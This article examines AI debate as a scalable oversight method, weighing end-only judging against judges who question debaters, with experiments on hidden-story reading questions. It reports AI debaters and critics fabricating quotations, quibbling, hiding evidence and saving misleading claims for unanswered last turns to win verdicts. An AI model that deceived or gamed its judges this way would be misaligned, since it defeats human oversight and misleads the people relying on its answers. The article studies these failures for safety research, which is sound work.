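# Judging an AI debate only at the end or taking part while it runs

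## How an AI debate works and where the judge can come in

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their human supervisors. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who could not settle the question alone decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for training models whose work people can no longer check directly. In that version, the judge speaks only once, after the debate ends. Other researchers have since let the judge question the debaters, report which answer they are leaning toward, or steer the argument during the debate. Researchers disagree about which arrangement serves the judge better.

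Developers need such a method because they train models to produce outputs that people rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Irving and colleagues rank tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and can only recognise success in others, such as a robot's backflip. In still harder tasks, the flaws are too subtle for the person to find. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences, which even an expert would find very hard to assess. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an agent that works for twelve hours in a sealed datacentre and sends back something like a research paper, replacing one or two weeks of human labour. Someone who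 rates that paper by how sound it seems will train the agent to produce work that seems sound. Researchers call the problem of giving accurate feedback on work that is too hard for the rater to assess directly *scalable oversight*.

Debate sets an equally capable model to look for flaws in another model's answer. A person who would never have found a mistake may still recognise it once somebody points it out. The opposing debater is able to find the mistake and has a reason to mention it, because only one side can win. It may also allege a mistake that is not there, so the other side gets to reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches a point the judge can assess. Debate depends on the hypothesis, which Irving and colleagues state openly, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Where this holds, honesty is the best way to win. They treat whether it holds for a particular kind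 of question as an empirical matter.

### The parts of a debate

A debate runs in *rounds*. In each round every debater takes one turn, and so does the judge if the judge takes part. The debaters may write at the same time, without seeing each other's latest turn, or one after the other. The *transcript* is the written record of everything said. At the end the judge picks a winner or gives a *credence*, the judge's probability that an answer is correct, such as 70 percent for one answer and 30 percent for the other. The judge may be a person or a *judge model*, an AI system that stands in for a person.

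To measure what the opponent contributes, experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, as a worst-case version of ordinary training on human ratings. They also doubled the consultant's length limit so that a round of consultancy could be as long as a round of debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, consider assigned answers an unfair handicap because the consultant has to defend answers it would not endorse, so their consultant argues for the answer it produced itself.

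In a consultancy, the judge usually asks questions. Comparing it with a debate whose judge is silent therefore changes both the format and the judge's role. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, dealt with this by running both formats with and without questions from the human judge. In the consultancy without human questions, a language model questioned the consultant and a person read the exchange.

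### What a verdict is for

Someone with a question can use a verdict to decide whether to accept an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a case of this kind with a single expert. A person checks what a model says, then accepts it, rejects it or asks again. The person cares about this one answer and has some reason to spend time on it.

A developer can instead turn the verdict into a reward, so that training reinforces whatever the winning debater did. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and the same model in a second role argues that the solution is wrong. The opposing answers in a debate can be as simple as "this is correct" and "this is not". A weaker judge model then votes eight times. If six votes favour the solution, its writer receives a reward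 of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The experimenters chose a weak judge to imitate a supervisor less capable than the model.

In this second use, the debate is part of training. Irving and colleagues point out that once training is over, the model can state its answer without a debate. They also expect training to need more verdicts than people have time to give, so they propose that a model learn to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. How much a human judge can take part therefore depends on what the verdict is for. A person with one difficult decision to make has time to question both sides, but in a long training run a judge model would have to ask most of the questions.

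### How far the judge can enter

A judge is least involved in *end-only judging*, which means reading a finished transcript of fixed length and then deciding. Nothing the judge thinks can affect what the debaters write. Khan and colleagues call this format static debate, and in their experiments it lasts three rounds. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also used three turns per debater, of at most 100 words each. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, read one debate, and then answered again. The debaters never learned what a participant had thought beforehand.

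A judge can also choose when to stop. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge decided after each round whether to end the debate or pay a small price for another. The judge's score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final credence in the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Certainty in the right answer, reached without continuing, scores 0, and a credence of 50 percent scores −1. On average a judge does best under this rule by reporting honestly. The penalty is small: for a judge at 90 percent, another round is worth buying if it raises that credence by even two points.

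Deciding when to stop the debate is a borderline case of taking part. The judge acts while the debate is running but says nothing, and the debaters learn only that the judge wants to hear more. Even so, the judge's power to continue can change how they argue. A debater who knows which turn is the last can save a dubious claim for it, when no reply is possible. Doing so is risky if there may always be another round. *Meta-Moderator* (2026), which describes a model that oversees discussions among other models, treats the choice between stopping and continuing as a minimal form of control, separate from richer interventions such as requesting a counterexample. It seems best to keep it separate here too, because *interactive judging* begins when the judge communicates something of substance to the debaters, and a decision to continue falls just short of that.

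A judge who reports a credence between rounds is taking part while the debate runs. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges reported one before the opening statements and another on each later turn, and both debaters could see it. A debater that sees its side at 30 percent can tell that it is losing, but the number doesn't explain why.

In the interactive debate that Khan and colleagues describe, the judge may write a statement between rounds to ask for clarification, pick out a sub-problem or put a question to one debater. The statement is added to the transcript, where both debaters can read it. In a three-round debate, the judge can do this twice before the verdict. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also lists interactive debate as a separate variant from the standard format, in which only the debaters speak.

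The most involved judge directs the argument, either by confining the debaters to one sub-question or by placing a burden of proof on one of them, which means saying what it must show to win. Michael and colleagues allowed both. They also suggest that a judge might announce a severe penalty for lies or require a reply to every claim. One of their transcripts concerns a story in which a Russian spy sells arms to two Cubans. The judge told one debater that it would win if the sale turned out to be part of a plan to frame the buyers, so both sides then knew what would decide the debate.

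A debate can also narrow without the judge's help. In the designs that Buhl and colleagues discuss, the debaters narrow the dispute to one sub-problem, and the judge rules only on that. This is still end-only judging, because the judge takes no part in the narrowing.

Experiments sometimes combine these degrees of involvement. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges could stop the debate, report how confident they were in each answer, ask questions and impose burdens of proof, all in a single session. Khan and colleagues' interactive judges could speak but could not end the debate early. Any difference between the two studies' results could therefore come from any of several features of the judge's role.

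### The hidden-information experiment

To test a judge, experimenters need questions that the judge cannot answer alone but whose answers they can check. Both of these studies used questions about a story that the debaters could read, while the judge saw only the parts of it that the debaters chose to quote.

The stories and questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test for language models. Its texts average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The debate experiments use its fiction, mainly science-fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s. Hired writers, most of them with a background in literature or teaching, read each text in full and wrote questions with four possible answers. Five people then tried each question, with 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. Other people answered after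 reading the whole text without a time limit. A question counts as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong and the unhurried ones got it right. The unhurried readers also named the most tempting wrong answer, the "best distractor".

For a debate, the experimenters keep the correct answer and the best distractor and assign one to each debater. The stories are obscure fiction, so general knowledge is of little use to the judge. Michael and colleagues also dropped questions that a sentence or two of the story might settle. They allowed each debater 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, so one round could reveal at most about 1.8 percent of an average story.

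These debates depend heavily on quotations, because a debater could otherwise invent a plot to suit its answer. Khan and colleagues used a program that compares each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marks it as verified only if the words match. They told judges to trust only verified quotations. Even these can mislead, because the program doesn't check what the words mean in the story or what comes just before them.

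The design also defines expertise narrowly, since the debaters have read something the judge has not but need not be better at reasoning. Elasky and colleagues instead use programming and logic problems that the judge can see in full but whose answers are hard to check. A judge who asks about a hidden story can get a passage they have no other way to see, while a judge who asks about a visible problem mostly gets more explanation of material they already have.

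### One question, run both ways

Suppose two AIs debate a question about a short story that the judge has not read. In the story, a man named Dunning keeps the landing beacon on a small frozen moon. When a supply ship approaches with his replacement aboard, he switches off the beacon, and the ship turns back. The debate is about why he did it. One debater must argue that he feared the ice under the landing field would break, which is the correct answer. The other must argue that he wanted to keep his job. The judge starts by giving each answer a 50 percent chance of being correct.

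Round one is the same in both runs. The ice debater quotes "The ice had been groaning since supper" and argues that Dunning could hear the field giving way. The job debater quotes Dunning himself, "They'll have to carry me off this rock", and reminds the judge who was on the ship. The program verifies both quotations.

In the first case, the judge stays silent and reads the transcript afterwards. This judge will want to know whether Dunning ever told anyone about the ice, as a man worried for a ship might be expected to do, but the debaters can't know this question matters to the judge. In round two, each debater attacks what looks weakest in the other's case. The job debater finds a line saying that the ice "groaned every winter and never once split". The ice debater shows that Dunning's remark about being carried off dates from a quarrel years earlier. Both objections succeed, and the debate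 ends without anyone mentioning a warning. The judge settles on 55 percent for the ice.

In the other run, the judge reports a credence of 50 percent after round one and asks both debaters whether Dunning had told anyone about the ice. In round two, the ice debater answers by quoting "Three reports he had sent about that field". The job debater accepts that the reports exist, but argues that a keeper who wanted no successor had every reason to call the field unsafe. It quotes a company clerk who said, "Nobody sends a new man to a bad field." The judge finds this argument ingenious but a little strained, and ends with a credence of 75 percent for the ice.

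The credences are invented, like the story, so they are not evidence for either arrangement. The two versions differ in the content of round two. The ice debater brought up the reports in response to the judge's question, but answering it used up the debaters' limited space, so this judge never learns that the ice groaned every winter or that Dunning's remark was years old. The job debater also learned from the question what the judge doubted, and built its explanation to fit. A better ice debater might have guessed that any judge would want to hear about a warning, and quoted the reports without being asked.

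## The case for a verdict only at the end

The silent judge in the story of the landing beacon finished at 55 percent because neither debater had mentioned Dunning's reports. Defenders of end-only judging would blame the ice debater for this and say that the way to fix bad debates is to get better debaters. They would argue that the opponent is better placed than the judge to ask questions, since the opponent knows the material and is trying to win.

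### The judge's part in the 2018 protocol

In the original design by Irving and colleagues, both agents see the question and each states an answer. Nobody assigns them sides, so they may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements only after the debate has ended, and then names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning.

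The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent resigns because it believes nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels ready to decide. After Bob's first answer, the judge might have forgotten about the passport and thought Bali was obviously right. After Alice's objection, the judge might have settled on Alaska, not knowing about the faster service. A judge invited to ask a question after "Bali" would probably have asked about the weather, having forgotten that the passport was a problem.

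Irving and colleagues leave out questions from the judge, but they never argue that such questions would do harm. They suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements to check whether it is settling down, but no step of the protocol passes the answer on to the agents.

They come closest to arguing against human questioners when they compare debate with *amplification*, a method in which a person splits a hard question into smaller ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. In its simplest form, amplification depends on a person, or a model imitating one, to think of the right smaller questions. Debate can still work when people can't do this, for instance because there are too many possible questions to consider, since the opponent has been trained to find the one that matters. They add that amplification no longer has this disadvantage if its questioner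 is also trained as an adversary. So they are arguing for a strong questioner with a reason to find fault, and a human judge is unlikely to be the strongest one available.

The paper also considers having the judge score each exchange of statements separately, but warns that this may be much harder than judging the whole debate. An amateur can easily tell who won a game of Go but struggles to say which moves were mistakes. A judge who intervenes after round one faces a similar difficulty, because they must choose which statement to question before seeing where the argument leads.

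### The argument from the zero-sum game

The main argument for silence can be set out in three premises:

1. The game is zero-sum, so anything that damages one debater's case helps the other to win.
2. Each debater therefore gains by exposing the weakest claim its opponent has made.
3. A useful question from the judge is one that would expose a weak claim.

The opponent therefore already has a reason to raise any useful question the judge might ask. If a question would instead bring out missing support for an answer, the debater defending that answer has a reason to provide that support.

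Rules can make a debate zero-sum, but the debaters must also try to win. Khan and colleagues found that language models often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer, despite instructions not to. A debater that concedes makes the judge look more accurate than a real contest would. Training seems to fix this. Kenton and colleagues told their critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to material flaws, but rewarded it whenever the judge rejected the solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because the reward had overridden the instruction. In preliminary runs that allowed draws, debate did no better than training without a critic.

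A debater gains by attacking whatever the judge will believe is weak, whether or not it is. The same critic learned to point out steps that the solution had skipped, but it also learned to quibble over the wording of problems. When the experimenters weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations. Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this. A Go player who is behind will start a large, risky fight, because losing by more is no worse than losing by a little. A debater who is behind may likewise search for a subtle true argument, or may try a lie. They suggest that judges could award graded scores instead of a simple win or loss, so that a reckless gamble lowers a debater's score on average.

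A theoretical result also supports the premise. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, one debater breaks a claim into sub-claims and the other looks for a flawed one to show the judge. If the original claim is wrong, an opponent who follows the protocol honestly wins with overwhelming probability, whatever the first debater does. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas that of the earlier prover-estimator protocol holds only on average over many questions. The theorem shows that a winning honest strategy exists, but not whether a trained model will find it.

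The honest debater may argue badly. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind every wrong human verdict in their main test and recorded the causes, often more than one per verdict. In 67 percent of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its evidence poorly. Often the story contained a line that proved its case or disproved a rival claim, but the debater never quoted it. In 26 percent, the debater had failed to answer its opponent's arguments properly. These debaters had an incentive to expose the other side's weak claims but still missed them. When weaker models debated, human accuracy fell below the 86 to 92 percent seen across the study's end-only debates between versions of GPT-4.

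Giving both sides the same model, as Irving and colleagues recommend, prevents a strong liar from overwhelming a weak truth-teller, but it doesn't help if both are too weak to find the decisive evidence. Elasky and colleagues similarly conclude that when the judge can see the whole problem, extra rounds don't help if the critic is no better than the judge.

This is the most serious gap in the argument, but the judge may not be able to fill it. In the consultancies of Khan and colleagues, which had no opponent, the most common cause of a wrong verdict, in 74 percent of cases, was that the judge had failed to draw out the key evidence from an expert defending the wrong answer. Judges often suspected that something was missing and asked for it. The expert then quoted something else, and the judges couldn't tell whether the expert was hiding a passage or had none to show. An opponent who has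 read the story can quote the missing passage.

The premise about useful questions is weakest when only one judge has a particular doubt. Debaters trained on many verdicts can learn what judges in general want to know, and can easily guess that they should warn about the ice, but they can't learn that this judge grew up beside a frozen lake and thinks groaning ice is harmless. Someone who defends keeping the judge silent can reply that a debate shouldn't be built around a doubt that other judges won't share, but this assumes there are other judges.

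### One transcript, many readings

A finished transcript makes it easy to use several judges. They can read the same debate separately and at different times, and none of them affects what the others read. Irving and colleagues propose a majority vote among randomly chosen judges as one remedy for people's tendency to favour arguments whose conclusions they already believe. They also need a shared transcript to test how well a model has learned to predict human verdicts, which developers can do by giving the same debate to the model and to a person.

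Khan and colleagues measured how pooling human verdicts affects accuracy. They had between four and eight verdicts on each question in each format, and calculated how accurate groups of different sizes would have been. The best methods added up the judges' confidence in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total. With up to six verdicts, this raised accuracy in debate from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent. The test had only 47 questions, so the difference between 95 and 98 percent is one or two questions.

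This result supports end-only judging less than it seems to. Each judge read a separately generated debate, so the pooled verdicts came from different arguments as well as different readers. The paper leaves open whether pooling helped by cancelling out the judges' mistakes or the honest debaters'. Most wrong verdicts involved poorly chosen evidence, and if a transcript lacks a key quotation, everyone who reads it will miss that quotation. Pooling six verdicts on one debate would therefore probably help less than pooling one verdict from each of six debates. Pooling also helped the formats in which the judge asked questions. The advantage of end-only judging is that a finished debate can be given to more readers, whereas each new verdict from a judge who takes part requires a new debate.

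A smaller result in the same paper is closer to true reuse. When GPT-4-Turbo judged each debate several times and the majority verdict counted, accuracy rose by four percentage points, and three votes were enough to get the whole gain.

Carro and colleagues collected verdicts on scientific and technological claims, then formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. By majority vote, the groups were right 43.1 percent of the time before reading and 62.5 percent after. With votes weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8 and 65.3 percent. Both figures in each pair describe groups of three, so the rise measures the effect of reading the debate, not the effect of adding two judges. The nearest comparison for the latter is the 61.3 percent that individual readers scored in a largely overlapping pool, which suggests that voting added a few points at most. Where participants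 then discussed the debate with one another, accuracy stayed almost the same, at 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after. This supports having judges read silently and separately, which is much easier to organise than a meeting.

Panels of models did worse. Carro and colleagues built panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some copies to start with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one. Reading the debate produced no significant gain under either kind of voting, and panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Requiring the judges to agree on an answer lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Discussing the debate raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, but those judges also had different personas, and the experimenters did not test voting in mixed panels.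 Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote can't remove a mistake that most of the voters share. A developer who has one judge model read each transcript eight times should expect a steadier score, but it may not be more accurate.

A fixed transcript also lets researchers check the judge for bias. Judge models often favour an answer because of where it appears, so Khan and colleagues had them judge each end-only debate twice, the second time with the positions of the answers and arguments swapped. Sometimes a model reversed its verdict after the swap and was still more than 98 percent confident. The swap was easy because the debaters never referred to themselves or each other by letter. Human judges who ask questions use names and letters, so the experimenters had to run a separate interactive debate for each order.

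Debate transcripts can be kept for audit whether or not the judge took part, but a judge's remarks make a transcript less suitable for a second opinion. When Khan and colleagues used human debates from an earlier study to train a judge model, they had to delete the judge's last comment, because judges often wrote that they were leaning towards one answer. A second judge who reads such remarks learns what the first one thought, so the second verdict is no longer independent.

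### The unanswered last word

The main objection to this arrangement is that a debater can save a misleading quotation for the last turn of a fixed-length debate, when nobody can reply. A judge who takes part could ask about it if the format allowed one more question.

The first debate experiment suggests how much the last turn can matter. Irving and colleagues had two programs argue over which digit a handwritten image showed. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they revealed, one per turn. One program was honest and the other had to mislead. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest program won 81.5 percent of games if it moved second, and therefore last, but only 67.4 percent if it moved first. When the liar had to name its false digit at the start, the figures were 90.4 and 87.4 percent. This commitment reduced the advantage of moving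 last from 14 percentage points to three. Most later experiments fix the answers in advance, which should limit this advantage in a similar way. But the pixels were always genuine, and a debater making a closing argument in words has more room to deceive.

Kenton and colleagues tested trained models in a two-turn format where the critic spoke last, and the critic bluffed when the judge was weakened. They then gave the writer of the solution a final reply, which the writer used for bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. The weakened judge still did better with the extra turn, apparently because answering the critic's bluffs helped more than leaving the final reply unanswered hurt. Elasky and colleagues found that removing all the rebuttals left between 94 and 99 percent of verdicts unchanged, so closing statements can't have changed many verdicts. But their judges could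 see the whole problem. In a hidden-information experiment, a new quotation in the last round may be the judge's only evidence on some point.

Adding rounds only postpones the problem. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds and found no improvement with their strongest judge model, and a weaker judge became less accurate after the second round.

A common remedy is to make the turns simultaneous. Carro and colleagues chose this format because earlier work had shown that judges can favour whoever speaks second. It makes the contest fair, but it leaves two closing statements unanswered instead of one. Giving both debaters an equal chance to mislead offers the judge some protection only if honest closing statements are usually more convincing. Irving and colleagues also warn that simultaneous turns may make the game harder to learn. They suggest instead holding two debates, with the speaking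 order reversed in the second, which doubles the judge's reading.

The other remedy is to hide which round is the last. Suppose a false claim is worth *G* to a debater if the debate ends before anyone answers it, and costs *L* if the opponent gets to expose it. If *q* is the chance that the current round is the last, the claim pays only when

*qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*

In a known final round, *q* is 1, so any gain is enough to make the claim worthwhile. If each round has a one in four chance of being the last, the gain has to be more than three times the loss. The deterrent is weakest for a debater that already expects to lose, because it has little to lose from exposure. The deterrent also depends on an opponent skilled enough to expose the claim.

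In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debaters didn't know when the debate would end because the judge decided when to stop. A program could create the same uncertainty without the judge by choosing the number of rounds at random and not telling the debaters. However, some debates would then stop just before an honest debater's best reply.

Irving and colleagues offer a way to check whether the last word is deciding verdicts. If a debate has gone on long enough, further argument should no longer change the judge's mind, and if opinions are still swinging at the final statement, the method isn't working. This is easy to test with finished transcripts. Some judges read the whole debate, others read a copy without the last round, and the debaters learn nothing from either group. A large difference between the two groups' verdicts would mean that unanswered claims, or honest evidence that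 came too late for a reply, were settling the result.

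## The case for a judge who takes part

Before settling on their protocol, Michael and colleagues at New York University (NYU) tried debates in which the judge said nothing and the debaters took turns until both agreed to stop. Debaters weren't always sure whether they had dealt with an objection, and an opponent could bait them into arguing the same point again. Judges sometimes had basic misunderstandings that nobody cleared up. The debates often ended too soon, because honest debaters knew the story and overestimated how convincing their case was to a judge who didn't.

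The researchers ran these small pilots on themselves and published no figures from them. Still, the pilots are the reason they gave the judge a turn, which they later recommended keeping in future experiments that train models to debate.

### The judge's turn

The judge first reads the question and the two answers, without any arguments, and reports a credence in each answer and any initial thoughts. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, debater A and debater B take turns in that order until the judge ends the debate.

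On each turn the judge can write up to 750 characters, the same limit as a debater. The judge can ask questions, explain how they understand the story so far, or tell a debater what it has to prove. The judge also submits an updated credence, which both debaters can see, and chooses whether to continue or stop. The judge sees the debaters' speeches only after both have submitted them, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay might have given them away.

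### What the judge can do with it

One purpose of the judge's turn is to show debaters what the judge has misunderstood. Michael and colleagues published a debate about *The Cool War*, a story in which a Russian spy named Pashkov sells arms to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge gave the correct answer only 30 percent and complained that its debater had not mentioned arms. The debater pointed out that it had quoted a line about "a cache of small arms". The judge admitted the mistake and moved to 60 percent, but added, "I don't understand how buying the arms=then being arrested". The debater replied with a line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car. The judge ended the debate at 99 percent.

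A silent judge might have caught the first mistake by rereading, but could not have asked how the sale led to the arrests. Still, the debater might have quoted the invoice without being asked. The researchers also chose this transcript because the debate had gone well, so it shows how a judge's question can help but not how often that happens.

The judge can also insist on a reply. In another debate, which the researchers picked at random for publication, the question was what entitled a woman named Starre to claim an asteroid. One debater quoted her explanation that, by common law, small asteroids belong to whoever is on them. The other said her grandfather had bought it for her. The judge asked the second debater to respond to the quotation, and it answered that Starre was lying. The judge then asked for evidence of the lie and of the purchase, received none, and chose the common-law answer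 with 99 percent confidence. The questions showed that the second debater could not support its case, although the judge was already 85 percent confident in the common-law answer before asking any.

A judge who can speak can also set the rules of argument. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to rule against any debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues relaxed this rule because their human debaters sometimes misread the story, but their judges still usually voted against obvious liars. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael suggests that judges should accept arguments only from debaters who follow stated rules of good faith. The opposing debater would help enforce the rules by pointing out violations.

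Such rules can mislead when the debater with the correct answer behaves badly. In one NYU debate, about whether a telepathic officer trusted a woman or manipulated her, that debater decided to lie about the story. Its opponent had claimed that the officer made the woman shoot her father, and the judge asked who had really fired the shot. Much of the debate was then about that question. The judge finally gave 99 percent to the wrong answer because the debater with the correct answer could not support its account of the killing. By steering the debate toward something one debater was lying about, the judge had made the lie more important than the original question.

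The judge's power to continue the debate makes it risky to save a false claim for last. Michael and colleagues suggest that this power helps explain why their debates worked when earlier ones, run by Alicia Parrish's group, had not. The earlier debates used questions from the same reading test but lasted only one or two turns. But they also gave the judge 90 seconds with the story itself and no chance to question anyone, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of open-ended length. Debaters also have less reason to fear a reply if judges tend to stop early, as many in the NYU study did.

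Better debaters would do less to weaken the argument from ambiguity. In the NYU experiment, an ambiguous question meant whatever its writer had intended, and the judge had to guess which answer the writer had marked correct. But someone using a debate to make a decision has their own reasons for asking. In the holiday example from the 2018 protocol, Alaska may be right for a person who wants mountains and Bali for one who wants to swim. Debaters could look for these preferences in a user profile or infer them from hints, but sometimes they would have to ask. Michael and colleagues suggest they might need to ask before committing to an answer.

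Julian Michael develops this point in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. A person's instruction may differ from what they want, and an overseer who sees only the instruction can't detect the difference. A judge model can apply shared standards of evidence to many debates, but people also differ in what they value, so no single debater could know which arguments matter to everyone. Even the person asking may be wrong about what they want, or a debater may talk them into framing the question against their own interests. Letting the judge explain the question supplies the missing context, but debaters could manipulate that explanation.

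This reason applies mainly when the judge is also the person who will use the answer. A hired judge reading a debate for a training run knows no more than the debaters about what an absent user meant. The NYU experiment could not have measured this benefit, because someone other than the judge had already set the answers to its questions.

### When the judge doesn't know what to ask

A question helps only if the judge has some idea of what is missing. That is especially hard to know in consultancy, because no opponent is there to point to the evidence. Michael and colleagues reviewed the wrong verdicts in their human consultancies and found that in 52 percent (about 13 of 25), the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The 74 percent that Khan and colleagues found is not directly comparable, because it includes consultancies in which a model asked the questions,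 and because their sessions ended after three rounds, whereas an NYU judge could keep asking.

The NYU judge who heard *The Cool War* as a consultancy had more time, but it was not enough. The consultant, a person defending the wrong answer, took 11 turns, while the debate ran for three rounds. The judge was suspicious and asked sensible questions, including what a debater for the other answer would say, and announced that from then on only verified quotations would count. The consultant replied in a helpful tone that the Cubans were arrested with arms, began to quote the passage, and then said there was no quotation space left. In the next lines, which the debate had brought out, the Cubans complain that "a fat little Russian" framed them.

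The judge had seen half of the decisive evidence, because the consultant had quoted a line in an earlier turn in which Pashkov pockets an invoice from the Cubans' table. But nothing marked the line as important, and the judge never learned that Pashkov later left the invoice in a stolen car. The judge ended at 60 percent for the wrong answer and noted that evidence might still be hidden.

A judge can expose a wrong answer through persistent questioning. In a consultancy about *Muck Man*, a story in which doctors adapt people's bodies to life on other planets, the consultant argued that the main benefit of the treatment was superhuman powers. The correct answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences. Each verified quotation came with its position in the story, so the judge could see where the consultant had stopped quoting, and asked it to fill particular gaps. For one gap, the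 consultant quoted the words on either side of a clause but left out the clause itself. The judge demanded the full passage, which revealed the missing words, "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". After nine turns from the consultant, the judge gave the correct answer a 90 percent probability. Michael and colleagues call this outcome atypical. It also depended on luck, since the revealing words were next to something the consultant had already quoted.

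In feedback sessions, the NYU participants worked out tactics for both sides. A dishonest consultant, asked for evidence for the other answer, could say that the story contained none. Judges learned to ask instead for evidence *against* the other answer, which made that reply harder to give. They also advised each other not to trust a consultant just because it engaged with their questions. Asking GPT-4, the model used in the study's AI consultancies, about the other answer often exposed its dishonesty. The researchers expected questioning to become harder as experts became better at hiding evidence.

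The judges of Khan and colleagues couldn't tell a hidden passage from one that didn't exist, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that the story does or does not contain a passage disproving the consultant's answer. The judge asks for one. If the passage exists, there is a probability *r* that the question will bring it out. If the consultant produces nothing, the judge's probability that no such passage exists should rise from one half to

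1 / (2 − *r*)

With a skilled liar, *r* might be 0.2, and an empty reply should move the judge only from 50 to 56 percent. If *r* were 0.9, the same reply should move the judge to 91 percent. These values are invented, and a real judge doesn't know *r*, because someone who hasn't read the story can't easily tell how well the consultant is hiding things.

An opponent that has read the story and wants to win changes this mainly by raising *r*. If it quotes nothing, that is better evidence that there was nothing to quote. Michael and colleagues found a possible sign of this with human experts. A consultant quoted an average of 402 characters of new text per round, while two debaters together quoted 362. The researchers suggest that consultants needed more evidence because nobody had reason to believe them without it, whereas a debater's claim became more credible when the opponent failed to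 refute it.

Opponents also miss things. In 46 percent of the wrong verdicts in the NYU human debates, the debater with the correct answer had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. A judge's question might still help in such cases, and good questions are easier to ask in a debate than in a consultancy because the judge can find gaps by comparing two competing accounts. In *The Cool War*, the judge could ask how the arms sale led to the arrests because a debater had already mentioned the arrests. The case for taking part is therefore strongest when the judge can draw on an opponent's objections.

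A recent comparison also suggests that questioning a single expert is a poor substitute for having an opponent. Carro and colleagues found that debates in which participants could not ask questions raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Consultancies, in which participants could question one expert, left it almost unchanged, going from 51.25 to 48.75 percent. The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, but it also finished higher. None of the debates allowed questions, so the experiment can't show what questions add once there is an opponent.

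### Newer arguments for an active overseer

Later debate experiments differ on whether to keep the judge's turn. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) kept it. In each of three rounds, human judges could question either of the two GPT-4o debaters or raise an issue they wanted addressed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* left out the judge's turn because Khan and colleagues had found no gain from it.

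Much of the recent argument for active human oversight comes from outside research on AI debate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as a loop in which a person monitors a system, decides whether something is wrong and, if so, intervenes. The person using the system may also be its overseer, as when a radiologist notices an inaccurate output, overrides it and reports the pattern to others. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly observes that chatbot providers tell ordinary users to check answers and that AI agents prompt them to approve actions.

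These accounts strengthen the argument from ambiguity, since they describe many situations where the judge is also the user. Their argument for intervening early is less relevant to debate, because an agent may do damage before anyone reads its log, while a debate produces only text until the judge decides. A judge who waits until the end can still reject both sides' arguments. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) considers where to direct limited human attention, and has an agent learn when to act alone and when to ask. That supports taking part at selected moments more than asking a question in every round.

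*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets a stricter standard for what a question can establish. A person reviews a claim by asking one model for details and checking them. A passed check counts as evidence only if a false claim would have had a known chance of failing it, however the model answered. Asking for clarification may help the person decide what to check next, but it doesn't count towards accepting the claim.

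The paper's main example is a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, draws one at random and compares it with the original records. If there are *J* requirements and at least one fails, a bad schedule passes *n* such checks with probability at most

(1 − 1/*J*)<sup>*n*</sup>

This assumes the organiser makes no mistakes, an assumption the paper later drops. The organiser can also follow up suspicious entries, as long as each round keeps a fixed chance of a random check. The guarantee then comes only from the random checks.

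Random checks can take a lot of work. With 50 requirements, the organiser would need 149 passes to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5 percent, about three times the work of checking the whole list once. Far fewer passes are needed when a false claim is likely to fail any given check. One randomised test of a matrix multiplication detects a wrong result at least half the time, so five passes bring the risk below 5 percent.

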